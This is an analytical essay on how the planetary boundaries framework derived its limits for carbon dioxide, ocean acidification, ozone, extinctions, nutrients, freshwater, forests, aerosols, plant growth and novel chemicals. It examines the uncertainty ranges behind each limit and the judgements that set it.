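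This calculation treats the ice sheets as one of the causes of the cooling. But ice sheets also respond to temperature, and as they shrink, the planet reflects less sunlight and warms further. In *Supporting Material for Target Atmospheric CO2* (2008), Hansen and his co-authors used a standard formula to show how much this matters:

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − g)

Here ΔT is the final warming, ΔT₀ is the warming that would occur if nothing else changed, and g is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, ΔT₀ is about 1.2°C. Fast feedbacks from water vapour, clouds and sea ice give a g of about 0.6, so the warming is 1.2 / 0.4, or 3°C. Slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation add about 0.2 to g, which raises the warming to 1.2 / 0.2, or 6°C. The models that Rockström and colleagues criticised included only the fast feedbacks. The figure of 6°C applies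 only while the planet has large ice sheets.

The planet began to cool about 50 million years ago, and ice spread across Antarctica about 34 million years ago. Hansen and colleagues also estimated deep-ocean temperatures over this period from oxygen in fossil shells. The Sun had brightened slightly, which should have warmed the planet, and the movement of the continents had too small an effect to explain the cooling. They therefore attributed most of the cooling to falling carbon dioxide, and concluded that the planet had been nearly free of ice until the concentration fell to 450 ppm, plus or minus 100.

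Rockström and colleagues inferred from this result that if large ice sheets formed when carbon dioxide fell to somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm, raising it back into that range might eventually melt them. They applied their placement rule and set the boundary at the low end of the range, 350 ppm.

#### From freezing to melting

Evidence of when an ice sheet formed does not by itself show when it would melt. Hansen and his co-authors inferred "that glaciation is reversible", in a passage quoted in *The Hansen et al ultimatum*, an article in the American environmental magazine Grist. But a reversible process need not reverse at the same point. The top of a thick ice sheet is high, cold and bright, which helps the ice survive in a climate too warm for it to have formed. Scientists call this gap between the thresholds for forming and melting hysteresis. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged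 that they did not know how large it was. If it is large, Antarctica's ice could survive well above 450 ppm, and a limit of 350 ppm would be more cautious for Antarctica than it appears.

Greenland's ice sheet is a reason for more caution. According to Hansen and colleagues, the northern ice sheets expanded only in the past 3 million years, long after Antarctica froze. If falling carbon dioxide drove the cooling, those ice sheets probably needed a lower concentration to form than Antarctica's did, and they may also begin to melt at a lower one. An estimate based on Antarctica's first freezing is therefore a poor guide to how much carbon dioxide Greenland's ice can withstand.

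Rockström and colleagues also counted at least nine parts of the climate system that might have thresholds, including the Indian monsoon. They intended their boundaries to avoid every known threshold of this kind, so the most sensitive part should determine the limit. The Antarctic evidence does not show that the large ice sheets are the most sensitive part.

Hansen and colleagues recommended reducing carbon dioxide to "at most 350 ppm, but likely less than that". They called 350 ppm an initial target and did not present it as a safe level. The planetary boundaries framework uses their proposed ceiling as the edge of the safe operating space.

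The ice would take time to melt after the threshold was crossed. Hansen and his co-authors calculated that about a third of the warming from a given rise in greenhouse gases appears within a few years, half within about 25 years and almost all within a millennium. They thought a large ice-sheet response was likely within centuries, rather than the several thousand years many scientists assumed, because seas had at times risen by a metre or more per century. They warned that irreversible damage was possible unless the overshoot of 350 ppm was brief.

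#### What the margin of 100 denotes

The placement rule depends on the margin as much as on the central estimate of 450. A margin of "plus or minus 100" can mean one standard deviation, a range with a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, or the outermost values considered possible. Hansen and colleagues give the margin in their abstract without saying which of these they mean. Rockström and colleagues do not define it either, and treat its two ends as the limits of a danger zone.

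Even if everyone respected a boundary of 350 ppm, the remaining risk of crossing the threshold would depend heavily on whether the uncertainty of 100 ppm represents one standard deviation or two. If the estimate of the threshold follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 450 ppm, one standard deviation implies a 16 per cent chance that the threshold lies below 350 ppm. Two standard deviations imply a chance of about 2 per cent.

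The margin also changed while the paper was in preparation. In a version dated 7 April 2008, Hansen and colleagues gave the concentration as 425 ppm, plus or minus 75. They later raised the central estimate to 450 ppm and widened the margin to 100. The lower end stayed at 350 ppm, so the boundary would have been the same with either version.

### The rule in formal terms

Let T be the unknown concentration at which the threshold lies, somewhere between a lower end L and an upper end U. Let F(x) be the probability that T is no higher than x. The framework sets the boundary B at the lower end:

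B = L

Someone willing to accept a probability a of crossing the threshold would instead set it at

B = F⁻¹(a)

This is the concentration at which the probability of having reached the threshold equals a. Under the framework's rule, the accepted risk of crossing the threshold is zero if T cannot be lower than L, and F(L) if it might be. For the normal distribution above, F(L) could be 2 or 16 per cent, depending on what the margin denotes.

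Scientists can apply B = L without knowing the shape of F, which is useful when they know little about where a threshold lies. But the rule leaves the accepted risk unstated, and the limit depends heavily on how scientists choose the end of the range. With B = F⁻¹(a), the tolerated risk is explicit and open to debate, but scientists must supply probabilities that they may not have good grounds for. Hansen and colleagues cite an attempt to apply a risk tolerance of 25 per cent to carbon dioxide, which gave a long-term limit of anywhere from 300 to 500 ppm, depending on climate sensitivity and other influences on the climate. People who agree on a tolerable risk can therefore still arrive at different limits if they disagree about F.

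#### Why a narrower zone can mean more danger

The 2015 revision of the framework narrowed the zone of uncertainty for climate change from 350–550 ppm CO2 to 350–450 ppm because evidence for the smaller range had accumulated. It cited changes already visible at 397 ppm, such as more intense and frequent heatwaves, heavier rain in many regions, worse drought in some and faster loss of polar ice.

These observations support the view that serious damage begins well below 450 ppm, but they are weaker evidence of where an abrupt threshold lies. Heatwaves can worsen steadily without a threshold, and none of the observations rules out an ice-sheet threshold at 500 ppm. The narrower zone makes more sense as a judgement about dangerous climate change in general than as a better estimate of the concentration at which Antarctica's ice would melt.

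To illustrate the effect of the change, suppose that T is equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, so that F is uniform. Nobody has shown this to be true, and the figures below are not forecasts.

| | Zone of 350–550 ppm | Zone of 350–450 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary under B = L | 350 ppm | 350 ppm |
| Boundary with 5% risk tolerated | 360 ppm | 355 ppm |
| Boundary with 25% risk tolerated | 400 ppm | 375 ppm |
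| Boundary with 50% risk tolerated | 450 ppm | 400 ppm |
| Chance that 423 ppm is past the threshold | 37% | 73% |

Narrowing the zone of uncertainty raised the estimated risk, because the lower end stayed at 350 ppm while the upper end moved down. The chance that the current concentration of 423 ppm is past the threshold doubled, but the boundary did not change. A boundary set at the lower end therefore does not show how quickly risk rises beyond it. Each additional ppm adds half a percentage point of risk in the wider zone and a full point in the narrower one.

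The probability depends on the distribution assumed for the threshold. If it is a normal distribution centred on 450 ppm, the chance that 423 ppm is past the threshold is 39 per cent if the margin of 100 ppm is one standard deviation and 29 per cent if it is two. Under any of these assumptions, being past the threshold means that the change would eventually follow if the concentration stayed at 423 ppm.

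#### The two measures of climate change

The zone of uncertainty for radiative forcing, the framework's other measure of climate change, runs from 1.0 to 1.5 watts per square metre. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues considered the two climate boundaries equivalent because cooling from aerosols at the time offset warming from greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. They warned that the carbon dioxide boundary would need adjusting if this balance changed.

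The zones of uncertainty for carbon dioxide concentration and radiative forcing roughly match at their lower ends but not at their upper ends. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre of forcing, so an increase from 280 to 350 ppm adds about 1.3 watts and an increase from 280 to 450 ppm adds about 2.7. The second figure is well above the forcing zone's upper end of 1.5 watts, even without counting other gases. This mismatch helps explain why the climate now falls in different risk zones on the two measures.

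The temperatures associated with the zone also depend on the choice of climate sensitivity. Richardson and colleagues equate 350–450 ppm with about 1–2°C of warming, close to what 3°C per doubling of CO₂ would give. At 6°C per doubling, the long-term figure that helped to justify the boundary in 2009, 350 ppm would eventually bring about 1.9°C. Some of that additional warming would come from the loss of the ice sheets that the boundary is meant to protect, so it may not occur in full if the boundary works. But the claim that warming at 350 ppm would stay near 1°C already assumes that the slow feedbacks remain small.

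### When people cross several boundaries at once

Rockström and colleagues assumed that people would respect all the boundaries at once, which they called a "strong" assumption, and the formal rule also depends on it. The climate's carbon dioxide threshold depends partly on how much carbon forests and oceans absorb, so F describes that threshold only when the other eight processes are within their limits.

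Each planetary boundary was set on the assumption that the others had not been crossed, but seven now have been. Rockström and colleagues expected most interactions between boundaries to shrink the safe operating space. For example, if climate change dried out farmland, less land would be available for crops, and the safe limit for land use would fall.

They also cited a simulation in which losing the northern Amazon rainforest altered winds and temperatures as far away as Tibet. Changes there could affect the Himalayan glaciers, a main source of water for hundreds of millions of people. The simulation replaced whole tropical forests with bare ground, so it shows that such distant effects are possible but not how strong they would be under realistic clearing.

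When a zone is narrow, a small shift in it would change the risk considerably. If damage to forests lowered the range for T from 350–450 to 330–430 ppm, the illustrative chance that 423 ppm is past the threshold would rise from 73 to 93 per cent. The risk could also rise more steeply even if the range stayed the same. Richardson and colleagues cite growing evidence that crossing the boundary for either climate change or biosphere integrity can make risk rise faster for the other.

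#### Combined changes to climate and forests

In their 2023 update, Richardson and colleagues used a computer model of the Earth system to test one combination, carbon dioxide and forest cover. They ran the model with carbon dioxide at 350, 450 or 550 ppm and with forest cover at the land boundary, at the upper end of the zone of increasing risk, or beyond that zone. They held these conditions fixed and followed the effects over about 800 years.

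The mildest case resembled the world of 1988, when carbon dioxide was about 350 ppm. In the model, 85 per cent of the original tropical and boreal forest and 50 per cent of the temperate forest remained. Land temperatures rose by at most another 0.6°C over the following 800 years and stayed within 1.3°C of the pre-industrial level. Land ecosystems released at most 68 billion tonnes of carbon.

One simulation held carbon dioxide at 450 ppm and reduced forests to 60 per cent in the tropics and the far north and 30 per cent in temperate regions. The land was 1.4°C warmer than in 1988 by 2100 and 1.9°C warmer by the end of the simulation. At the same concentration, the land absorbed carbon overall if forests remained at their boundary, but released 132 billion tonnes by 2100 and 211 billion in the long term if clearing continued into the high-risk zone.

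The model did not return this carbon to the air, because the researchers had fixed the concentration of carbon dioxide in advance. The omission could be important, since 211 billion tonnes of carbon would add about 100 ppm if all of it stayed in the atmosphere (1 ppm corresponds to about 2.1 billion tonnes). The oceans would absorb much of it over the centuries, but even if only a quarter remained, it would add about 25 ppm, a substantial part of the narrower zone.

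At 550 ppm with continued clearing, the land became 3.4°C warmer than before industrialisation and lost about 145 billion tonnes of carbon. This is less than the 211 billion tonnes lost at 450 ppm, probably because plants grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide. Richardson and colleagues call their assumptions about this effect optimistic, so real ecosystems could lose more carbon.

The researchers conclude that their results support placing both the climate and land boundaries at the lower end of their zones of uncertainty. The model supports the claim that a planet at both limits would remain fairly stable, and it shows that protecting forests makes the climate easier to stabilise. But the researchers tested carbon dioxide concentrations 100 ppm apart, so the results cannot show that 350 ppm is a better limit than 370 or 400 ppm. The model components they describe are air, oceans and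 living things, without the polar ice sheets whose history first led to the figure of 350 ppm. They also did not calculate how far the climate boundary should move when people cross the land boundary.

### No sharp line between increasing and high risk

Richardson and colleagues preferred the name "zone of increasing risk" because the zone's limits reflect more than scientific uncertainty in the usual sense. They write that a boundary marks the level beyond which further pressure could begin to change how the planet's physical and living parts interact. It does not mark or predict a single threshold for the whole Earth system. Under this definition, climate change is more like a slow variable, for which people have to judge when a gradual increase in danger has gone too far.

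They acknowledge that they cannot draw a sharp line between increasing and high risk. No theory tested against observations and models can yet identify when a rising risk of losing the Holocene-like state becomes a very high one. Their diagram therefore uses a gradual change of colour, from yellow through red to purple, following a method the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks.

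The gradual colours show this uncertainty better than a single number, but assessments still use numbers to classify each process. For carbon dioxide, the line between increasing and high risk is 450 ppm. If the upper end of the zone were 500 ppm instead, the illustrative chance that 423 ppm is past the threshold would fall from 73 to 49 per cent.

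## Where the individual limits come from

For the climate limit, Rockström and colleagues had evidence of the carbon dioxide level at which ice sheets once formed. They had no such direct evidence for most of the other processes, so they relied on chemical effects, natural background rates or, for nitrogen, a guess. They wrote that they could quantify only three of their boundaries "with some confidence" and that the other four numbers were tentative.

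### Ocean acidification and its revised baseline

Seawater starts to dissolve unprotected aragonite when the mineral's saturation falls below 1. Chemists know this threshold precisely, but it doesn't show how far above 1 the ocean should stay. Rockström and colleagues put the average for surface water at 3.44 before industrialisation and 2.9 in 2009, and cited a projection of 2.29 if carbon dioxide doubled. Even when the average is 2.29, saturation can be much lower in cold polar water. Projections showed large parts of the Southern and Arctic Oceans falling below 1 as early as 2030 to 2060.

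Many animals suffer well before their shells dissolve. If carbon dioxide doubled, some would build shells and skeletons 10 to 60 per cent more slowly. Reef scientists regard a saturation between 3 and 3.5 as marginal for corals and anything below 3 as extremely marginal. Rockström and colleagues weighed these effects and set the boundary at 80 per cent of the pre-industrial average, or 2.75, to keep polar surface waters above 1 and conditions adequate for most corals. They called this boundary a "subjective value".

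The evidence supports a saturation limit well above 1, but 75 or 85 per cent of the pre-industrial level would have fitted it about as well. A boundary of 2.75 falls within the range that the coral scale rates as extremely marginal. This is less of a concern because reefs grow in warm water, where saturation is higher than the global average.

Richardson and colleagues still found the ocean just inside the boundary in 2023. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found it just outside in 2025, using a different baseline and a different reading.

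| Aragonite saturation | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial value | 3.44 | about 3.58 | +0.14 |
| Boundary (80% of that value) | 2.75 | 2.86 | +0.11 |
| Current reading | 2.80 | 2.84 | +0.04 |
| Reading minus boundary | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

The revised baseline accounts for the whole crossing. The new reading, taken alone, would have moved the ocean slightly further inside the boundary.

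Richardson and colleagues gave 2.8 as an approximate figure, so rounding and differences in method could easily explain the gap of 0.04. The higher reading therefore does not mean that the ocean recovered. If the new baseline is the better estimate, the ocean had probably crossed the boundary by 2023 without anyone reporting it, whereas under the old baseline it has not crossed yet.

The high-risk line has also moved. In 2009 the zone of uncertainty ran from 80 down to 70 per cent of the pre-industrial value. Seventy per cent of the new baseline would be about 2.50, but the institute's high-risk line is 2.75, which was the old boundary. Richardson and colleagues had already used 2.75 in 2023 as both the boundary and the far end of the zone, so their zone had no width. The ocean is now only 0.09 above the high-risk line, and would be 0.34 above it under the 2009 rule.

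Carbon dioxide causes ocean acidification, so the climate and ocean limits constrain each other. Richardson and colleagues calculated that holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, the threshold for high climate risk, would lower aragonite saturation by 0.4 from its 1988–2018 average. Even if that average were 2.9, saturation would fall to 2.5, far into the high-risk zone for ocean acidification.

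### Ozone

Rockström and colleagues called the Antarctic ozone hole, which nobody had expected, a textbook example of a threshold. Industrial gases containing chlorine built up in the air and, together with icy clouds high above the pole, destroyed nearly all the ozone in the lower stratosphere each southern spring.

The ozone boundary nevertheless concerns the rest of the world. The ozone hole is awkward to express as a limit on one variable because it depends on cold, water vapour and sometimes nitric acid as well as on industrial gases. A thinner ozone layer over populated regions could also harm far more people and ecosystems by letting through more ultraviolet light. Outside the polar regions, however, Rockström and colleagues found "no clear threshold". They set the limit at a loss of less than 5 per cent at any latitude and did not explain why they chose that figure. Their summary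 table describes the ozone threshold as well established, although this is true only of the hole.

The researchers were less concerned about the exact figure for ozone because governments had already agreed, under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, to phase out the gases that deplete it. By 2005, concentrations of these gases in the lower atmosphere were 8 to 9 per cent below their peak. The table therefore describes the boundary as "implicitly agreed and respected".

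Richardson and colleagues kept the 5 per cent rule, which put the boundary at 276 Dobson units, and reported an ozone reading of about 284. Both numbers are close to the 2025 figures. They are global averages, but the rule applies at every latitude, and ozone over Antarctica and the far south still falls below the limit for three months each spring. According to Down To Earth's report on the 2026 assessment, the ozone layer's recovery has slowed and ozone remains below its mid-twentieth-century level.

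### Ten times the natural rate of extinction

Living things help regulate carbon, water and nutrients, and Rockström and colleagues wanted a limit that would protect this role. They concluded that there was no scientific way to measure that role for the whole planet, so they used the extinction rate as an interim substitute.

The extinction boundary is based on the natural rate estimated from fossils, which is between 0.1 and 1 extinctions per million species each year for marine organisms and mammals. The boundary is 10 per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 100. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 million plant and animal species. With that many species, the natural rate would be at most 8 extinctions a year, the boundary 80 and the high-risk line 800.

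Rockström and colleagues justified the boundary of 10 as "within an order of magnitude" of the background rate, meaning no more than ten times as high. No ecological finding identifies ten as the right factor. They used a background rate of 1, the top of the fossil range. Using the median for mammals, 0.3, would have given a boundary of 3.

The choice of boundary hardly affects how we judge the present, because people have crossed any boundary in this range. The 2009 estimate of the current rate was at least 100 extinctions per million species a year, and the 2025 assessment gives 100 to 1,000. The choice matters more when the boundary is used as a target. A world losing 80 species a year would count as safe, and Richardson and colleagues seem to have been uneasy about that, because they added an "aspirational goal" of about 1 extinction per million species a year.

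A count of extinctions also treats all species alike. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged that the loss of top predators, corals or kelp does disproportionate damage, so two planets with the same extinction rate could be in very different condition. They said that the *rate* of loss was unsustainable, not that the living world had already passed a limit. In their table, they also justified the boundary on the grounds that a massive loss of biodiversity is unacceptable "for ethical reasons". This is a value judgement about species themselves, and it would hold even if the planet remained stable without them.

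### Phosphorus and the risk of an oxygen-starved ocean

Phosphorus from fertiliser, sewage and detergents washes into the sea and feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up oxygen. When deep water runs out of oxygen, the sediment releases more phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Some researchers think this loop removed oxygen from much of the ocean several times in the distant past and caused mass extinctions of marine life.

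Rockström and colleagues assumed that about 1.1 million tonnes of phosphorus flow naturally into the sea each year. In a model of past ocean anoxic events, a sustained increase of only 20 per cent, or about 225,000 tonnes a year, could have been enough to trigger one. The team nevertheless set the boundary at ten times the natural flow, more than forty times that increase. People were already adding about 9 million tonnes a year, just within the boundary.

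The reason was that the trigger in the model had to last for many thousands of years, and at the present rate people would need about 10,000 years to double the ocean's phosphorus. Rockström and colleagues ran the same model with ten times the natural flow for 1,000 years. The share of the ocean without oxygen rose from 14 to 22 per cent, and kept rising for another 1,000 years after the flow returned to normal, but the ocean as a whole did not lose its oxygen. The researchers thought people could not keep up such a flow for longer, because known reserves of phosphate rock were at most 20 billion tonnes and mines extracted about 20 million tonnes a year.

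This argument makes a complete loss of oxygen unlikely, provided the model is right and nobody finds much larger reserves, but smaller disasters are harder to rule out. An increase from 14 to 22 per cent would enlarge the oxygen-free part of the ocean by more than half, and Rockström and colleagues expected widespread loss of oxygen in some coastal seas. They said that part of the difficulty was defining what counts as harmful. The upper end of their zone, at a hundred times the natural flow, was equally tentative.

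The later limits put more weight on damage nearer to farms. Richardson and colleagues kept an ocean boundary of 11 million tonnes of phosphorus a year and reported a flow of 22.6 million. That flow is more than double the 2009 estimate, though much of the difference probably comes from the estimation method. They also used a limit from the 2015 revision, 6.2 million tonnes a year of mined phosphorus spread on cropland, which is meant to prevent algae from choking lakes and rivers. They adopted an estimate that farmers applied 17.5 million tonnes, although other studies put the amount as high as 32.5 million. The 2025 assessment reports 18.2 million tonnes and judges phosphorus only against the cropland limit, which is unrelated to the ancient ocean.

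### Nitrogen and the "first guess"

There was no known global threshold for nitrogen, and no model of past disasters on which to base a limit. Rockström and colleagues proposed treating human nitrogen fixation as a giant valve that lets reactive nitrogen into the environment, and limiting the flow to 35 million tonnes a year. They called this limit "a first guess only".

In their published article, Rockström and colleagues described their guess of 35 million tonnes of nitrogen in two incompatible ways. In the table, they call it about 25 per cent of the nitrogen that ecosystems on land fix naturally, but in the text they call it about 25 per cent of the amount that people were fixing at the time.

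The arithmetic doesn't show whether the nitrogen limit of 35 million tonnes a year was meant as a quarter of what people fix or a quarter of what nature fixes, because the two flows were of similar size. By the proposal's figures, people were fixing about 150 million tonnes a year: 80 million in factories, 40 million through crops such as beans, and the rest through burning fuel and vegetation. A quarter of that is 37.5 million. If 35 million is instead a quarter of the natural flow, the natural flow is about 140 million tonnes, which agrees with the proposal's remark that people were fixing more nitrogen than nature.

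A quarter of the natural flow is a fixed benchmark, like the limits for extinctions and phosphorus, but a quarter of the current flow is a reduction target whose size depends on the year it is calculated. Applying the current-flow rule in 1960, when factories produced far less fertiliser, would have given a much lower "safe" amount.

The 2015 revision replaced the guess with 62 million tonnes, based on how much nitrogen farming could use before it polluted rivers and lakes beyond a strict water-quality standard. The upper end of the zone is 82 million tonnes. The new nitrogen limit has a clearer basis, but it still depends on which water-quality standard is chosen. Richardson and colleagues add that the damage depends critically on where farmers spread the nitrogen.

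Estimates of current nitrogen use vary widely. Richardson and colleagues adopted the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's figure of 190 million tonnes a year. Their other sources gave 112 million for factory-made fertiliser and 30 to 70 million for crops that fix their own nitrogen, a total of 142 to 182 million. The 2025 assessment used 165 million. The drop of 25 million tonnes in two years probably reflects this uncertainty, since a real fall of that size would be extraordinary. Every estimate of the total is well above 82 million tonnes.

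### Fresh water and departures from the past

Rockström and colleagues based their 2009 freshwater limit on scarcity. People can reach about 12,500 to 15,000 cubic kilometres of river and groundwater a year, and physical shortages begin when they withdraw more than 5,000 to 6,000. The researchers used these figures and separate assessments of soil moisture and ecosystems to set a limit of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year on *consumption*, the water that people use and do not return.

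The change from withdrawal to consumption makes the limit looser than it appears. People were withdrawing about 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year at the time and consuming about 2,600, or 65 per cent. At that ratio, consuming 4,000 would require withdrawing more than 6,000, which is past the point where shortages begin. Following the placement rule would have put the boundary nearer 3,300.

Richardson and colleagues replaced it with a limit on how unusual the planet's water has become. The calculation has six steps:

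1. Researchers divide the land that is free of ice into cells half a degree wide, about 55 kilometres at the equator.
2. For each cell, they estimate how much streamflow and soil moisture varied between 1661 and 1860.
3. They count a cell as disturbed when it is wetter or drier than this local range.
4. They add up the disturbed area and express it as a percentage of all ice-free land in each year.
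5. They find the percentage that the pre-industrial world exceeded only 5 per cent of the time, and make that the boundary.
6. They compare the disturbed area today with the boundary.

In 2023, step 5 produced boundaries of 10.2 per cent of the land for streamflow and 11.1 per cent for soil moisture. Streamflow was disturbed on 18.2 per cent of the land and soil moisture on 15.8 per cent. By this method, the world crossed the two boundaries in 1905 and 1929 respectively. Yet Richardson and colleagues put current water consumption at about 1,700 cubic kilometres a year, less than half of the 2009 limit.

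The new measure covers much that the old one missed, including dams, drained or dried soils, and places that have become too wet, but its link to harm is weak. The boundary is set so that about ten of the 200 pre-industrial years exceed it, and nobody supposes that the planet was in danger then. Richardson and colleagues *assume* that a marked departure from past conditions puts the water cycle's functions at risk. They call the boundaries "preliminary and highly precautionary" until researchers work out the effects of different levels of disturbance. The high-risk line of 50 per cent is also provisional.

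These figures also depend on models of past conditions, because nobody measured soil moisture around the world in 1700, and the researchers use two centuries to represent the whole Holocene. In the 2025 assessment, the boundary rose to 12.9 per cent for streamflow and 12.4 per cent for soil moisture, while the estimated disturbed area rose to 22.6 and 22.0 per cent. The disturbed area for streamflow was about 1.8 times the boundary in both assessments, so much of its apparent increase comes from the change in how it was measured. For soil moisture, the ratio rose from 1.4 to 1.8.

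### From cropland to remaining forest

The 2009 land limit allowed crops on no more than 15 per cent of ice-free land. About 12 per cent was under cultivation, which left room for roughly 400 million hectares of new fields. Rockström and colleagues thought a global threshold for land use was unlikely, but gave two examples of how land-use change could escalate. A little more clearing might tip the Amazon from rainforest into dry savanna. And if cities, biofuels and erosion took the best farmland, farmers would move to poorer soils, where they would need ever more land to grow the same amount of food.

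The number 15 is a rounded figure slightly above actual use, and it does not follow from either example. Rockström and colleagues expected people to reach it within decades. They added that the effects would depend on which land people farmed and how intensively.

Cropland is also a crude measure, since a hectare of ploughed grassland counts the same as a hectare of felled rainforest. The 2015 revision switched to the share of original forest still standing, and Richardson and colleagues kept this measure because forests were more strongly linked to the climate during the Holocene than any other type of vegetation. The limits are 85 per cent for both tropical forest and the boreal forest of the far north, and 50 per cent for temperate forest, where clearing has a weaker effect on the global climate. The weighted average of the three is 75 per cent.

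The world had 60 per cent of its forest left in the 2023 assessment and 59 per cent in 2025. The regional figures from 2023 vary much more:

| Forest | Remaining (%) | Boundary (%) | High-risk line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical, Americas | 83.9 | 85 | 60 |
| Tropical, Africa | 54.3 | 85 | 60 |
| Tropical, Asia | 37.5 | 85 | 60 |
| Temperate, Americas | 51.2 | 50 | 30 |
| Temperate, Europe | 34.2 | 50 | 30 |
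| Temperate, Asia | 37.9 | 50 | 30 |
| Boreal, Americas | 56.6 | 85 | 60 |
| Boreal, Eurasia | 70.3 | 85 | 60 |

Of the eight forests, only the temperate forest of the Americas is within its boundary. Three are past the high-risk line, although the global figure for land is in the zone of increasing risk. Richardson and colleagues point out that some of the regional changes since 2015 may come from new satellite methods.

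### Haze and the monsoon

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues did not set a limit for aerosols because they could not find one safe value for a mixture of soot, sulphate and dust, which behave differently. Some of these particles cool the surface while warming the air above it. The researchers knew that people had doubled the amount of most aerosols in the air, and that fine particles caused about 800,000 early deaths a year in cities.

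Scientists measure haze by its optical depth, which indicates how much sunlight the particles block. The 2015 revision set a limit of 0.25 for a single region, South Asia, because higher values there probably weaken the monsoon. Richardson and colleagues put the optical depth at 0.3 to 0.35 in South Asia and 0.4 in eastern China, compared with a global average of 0.14. In January 2026 the Earth Commission announced on its *Safe boundaries* page that its scientists had validated the South Asian limit and confirmed that dirtier air raises the risk of severe drought.

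Richardson and colleagues based their global limit on the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres. Most industrial haze hangs over the north and cools it, which shifts the tropical rain belt southwards, away from the regions that depend on the northern monsoons.

Volcanic eruptions provided a natural experiment. After Katmai in Alaska erupted in 1912 and El Chichón in Mexico in 1982, the difference in aerosol optical depth between the hemispheres peaked at 0.08 and 0.07 respectively, and the Sahel had droughts. Richardson and colleagues also used a model of deliberate sulphate release into the stratosphere, in which a difference of 0.2 cut monsoon rain in the northern tropics by about 10 per cent and rain over India by more than 20 per cent. They set the boundary at 0.1 and the high-risk line at 0.25, and described the zone between them as highly uncertain.

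Rain failed after eruptions that produced a smaller difference than the boundary allows, but this does not necessarily show that the boundary is too lenient. An eruption adds a short pulse of particles high above the clouds, on top of existing haze, while the boundary applies to the total averaged over a year. That average was about 0.076 in the 2023 assessment and 0.063 in 2025, up from an estimated 0.03 before industrialisation. The difference reached about 0.1 in the northern spring and summer. Richardson and colleagues note that haze already affects tropical monsoons, so it can do harm even when the annual average is within the boundary.

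### The human share of plant growth

The extinction rate is a poor measure of how well ecosystems work from day to day, so the 2015 revision included an index of how abundant wild species remain compared with their natural numbers. The index relied on expert opinion, lacked data for the oceans and had no clear link to how the planet functions. Richardson and colleagues replaced it with the share of plant growth that people take.

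Plants capture energy from sunlight, and nearly all life on land depends on the energy they do not use themselves. People reduce this supply by harvesting crops and timber and by replacing vegetation with fields and pastures that grow less. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the two effects together amounted to 16.8 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020.

This is 30 per cent of plant growth during the Holocene, which was 55.9 billion tonnes, but only 23.5 per cent of what natural vegetation could produce today. That potential has risen to 71.4 billion tonnes because extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster. The authors argue for using the Holocene figure. The additional growth takes carbon out of the air and slows warming, so people should not treat it as more to harvest. The 23.5 per cent figure is close to the quarter that Miljö & Utveckling reports for 2026, so the apparent fall since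 2025 probably comes from a change of denominator.

People now take the equivalent of about 30 per cent of annual plant growth in the preindustrial Holocene. Because most indicators of the living world are in steep decline, "Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries" infers that this is well beyond a safe level and probably in the high-risk zone. It then provisionally puts the boundary at 10 per cent and the high-risk line at 20. People passed 10 per cent in the late nineteenth century, when farming was expanding quickly and some observers were already worried about its effects.

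The inference supports a limit below 30 per cent but does not show whether it should be 10 or 15 per cent. It also treats the loss of plant growth as the cause of the decline, although hunting, pollution and invasive species contribute to it. People will still need food, wood and fibre. Richardson and colleagues want future societies to obtain more of these by increasing plant growth above its Holocene level, without using the growth that stores carbon.

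### No untested chemicals

In 2009, Rockström and colleagues considered two ways to limit chemical pollution. One was to set a limit for each long-lasting pollutant that spreads worldwide. For the insecticide DDT, for instance, researchers know the concentration at which birds of prey lay eggs with shells too thin to survive. The other was to look for harm, such as failing reproduction or damaged immune systems, whatever chemicals had caused it. They set no limit because companies were selling 80,000 to 100,000 chemicals, toxicity data existed for only a few thousand, and almost nobody had studied chemicals in combination.

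Richardson and colleagues base the boundary for synthetic chemicals on the share that industry releases without adequate safety testing, and they set it at zero. They argue that no amount of a new substance is safe while its effects on the planet are unknown, because DDT and the gases that destroyed ozone both seemed harmless when companies began to sell them.

This is a rule of conduct, not a measure of how much pollution the planet can bear. Industry could comply by testing everything thoroughly, even if the total quantity released grew. The authors concede that safety tests mostly measure toxicity, exclude mixtures and seldom assess effects on the Earth system, the only effects the framework covers. The variable also omits much of the category, such as nuclear waste and genetically modified organisms.

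Nobody knows what percentage of the chemicals released worldwide are untested. In a sample of chemicals registered in the European Union, about 80 per cent had been in use for at least ten years without a safety assessment. Because the limit is zero, it is clearly exceeded even without a global figure, but nobody can measure progress without one.

### The basis of each limit

In the table, "past data" means evidence from the Holocene or from just before industrialisation, unless otherwise noted. The last column lists the kind of evidence or choice that most influenced each number. The values are the most recent from the 2023 and 2025 assessments.

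| Limit | Past data | Threshold or known effect | Judgement | Mainly fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 350 parts per million | Starting point of 280 | Ancient ice sheets formed at 350–550 | Taking the low end of the range | Threshold |
| Aragonite saturation, 2.86 | Baseline of about 3.58 | Shells dissolve below 1; corals suffer earlier | Keeping 80% of the baseline | Judgement |
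| Ozone, 277 Dobson units | Baseline of about 290 | Ultraviolet damage; no global threshold | Allowing a 5% loss | Judgement |
| Extinctions, 10 per million species a year | Background rate from much older fossils | No known global threshold | Multiplying by ten | Judgement |
| Phosphorus reaching the sea, 11 million tonnes a year | Natural flow of 1.1 million | Modelled loss of oxygen in the ocean | Accepting a flow above the modelled trigger | Judgement |
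| Phosphorus on cropland, 6.2 million tonnes a year | Starting point of zero | Algae choke lakes and rivers | Deciding how much damage is too much | Known effect |
| Nitrogen, 62 million tonnes a year | Starting point of zero | Pollution of rivers and lakes | Choosing a water-quality standard | Known effect |
| Disturbed streamflow, 12.9% of land; soil moisture, 12.4% | Range of variation in 1661–1860 | None established | Using the 95th percentile | Past data |
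| Forest remaining, 75% | Original forest cover | Clearing alters the climate | Choosing a share for each forest type | Judgement |
| Haze difference, 0.10 | Modelled starting point of 0.03 | Rain failed after eruptions and in a model | Placing the limit within uncertain evidence | Known effect |
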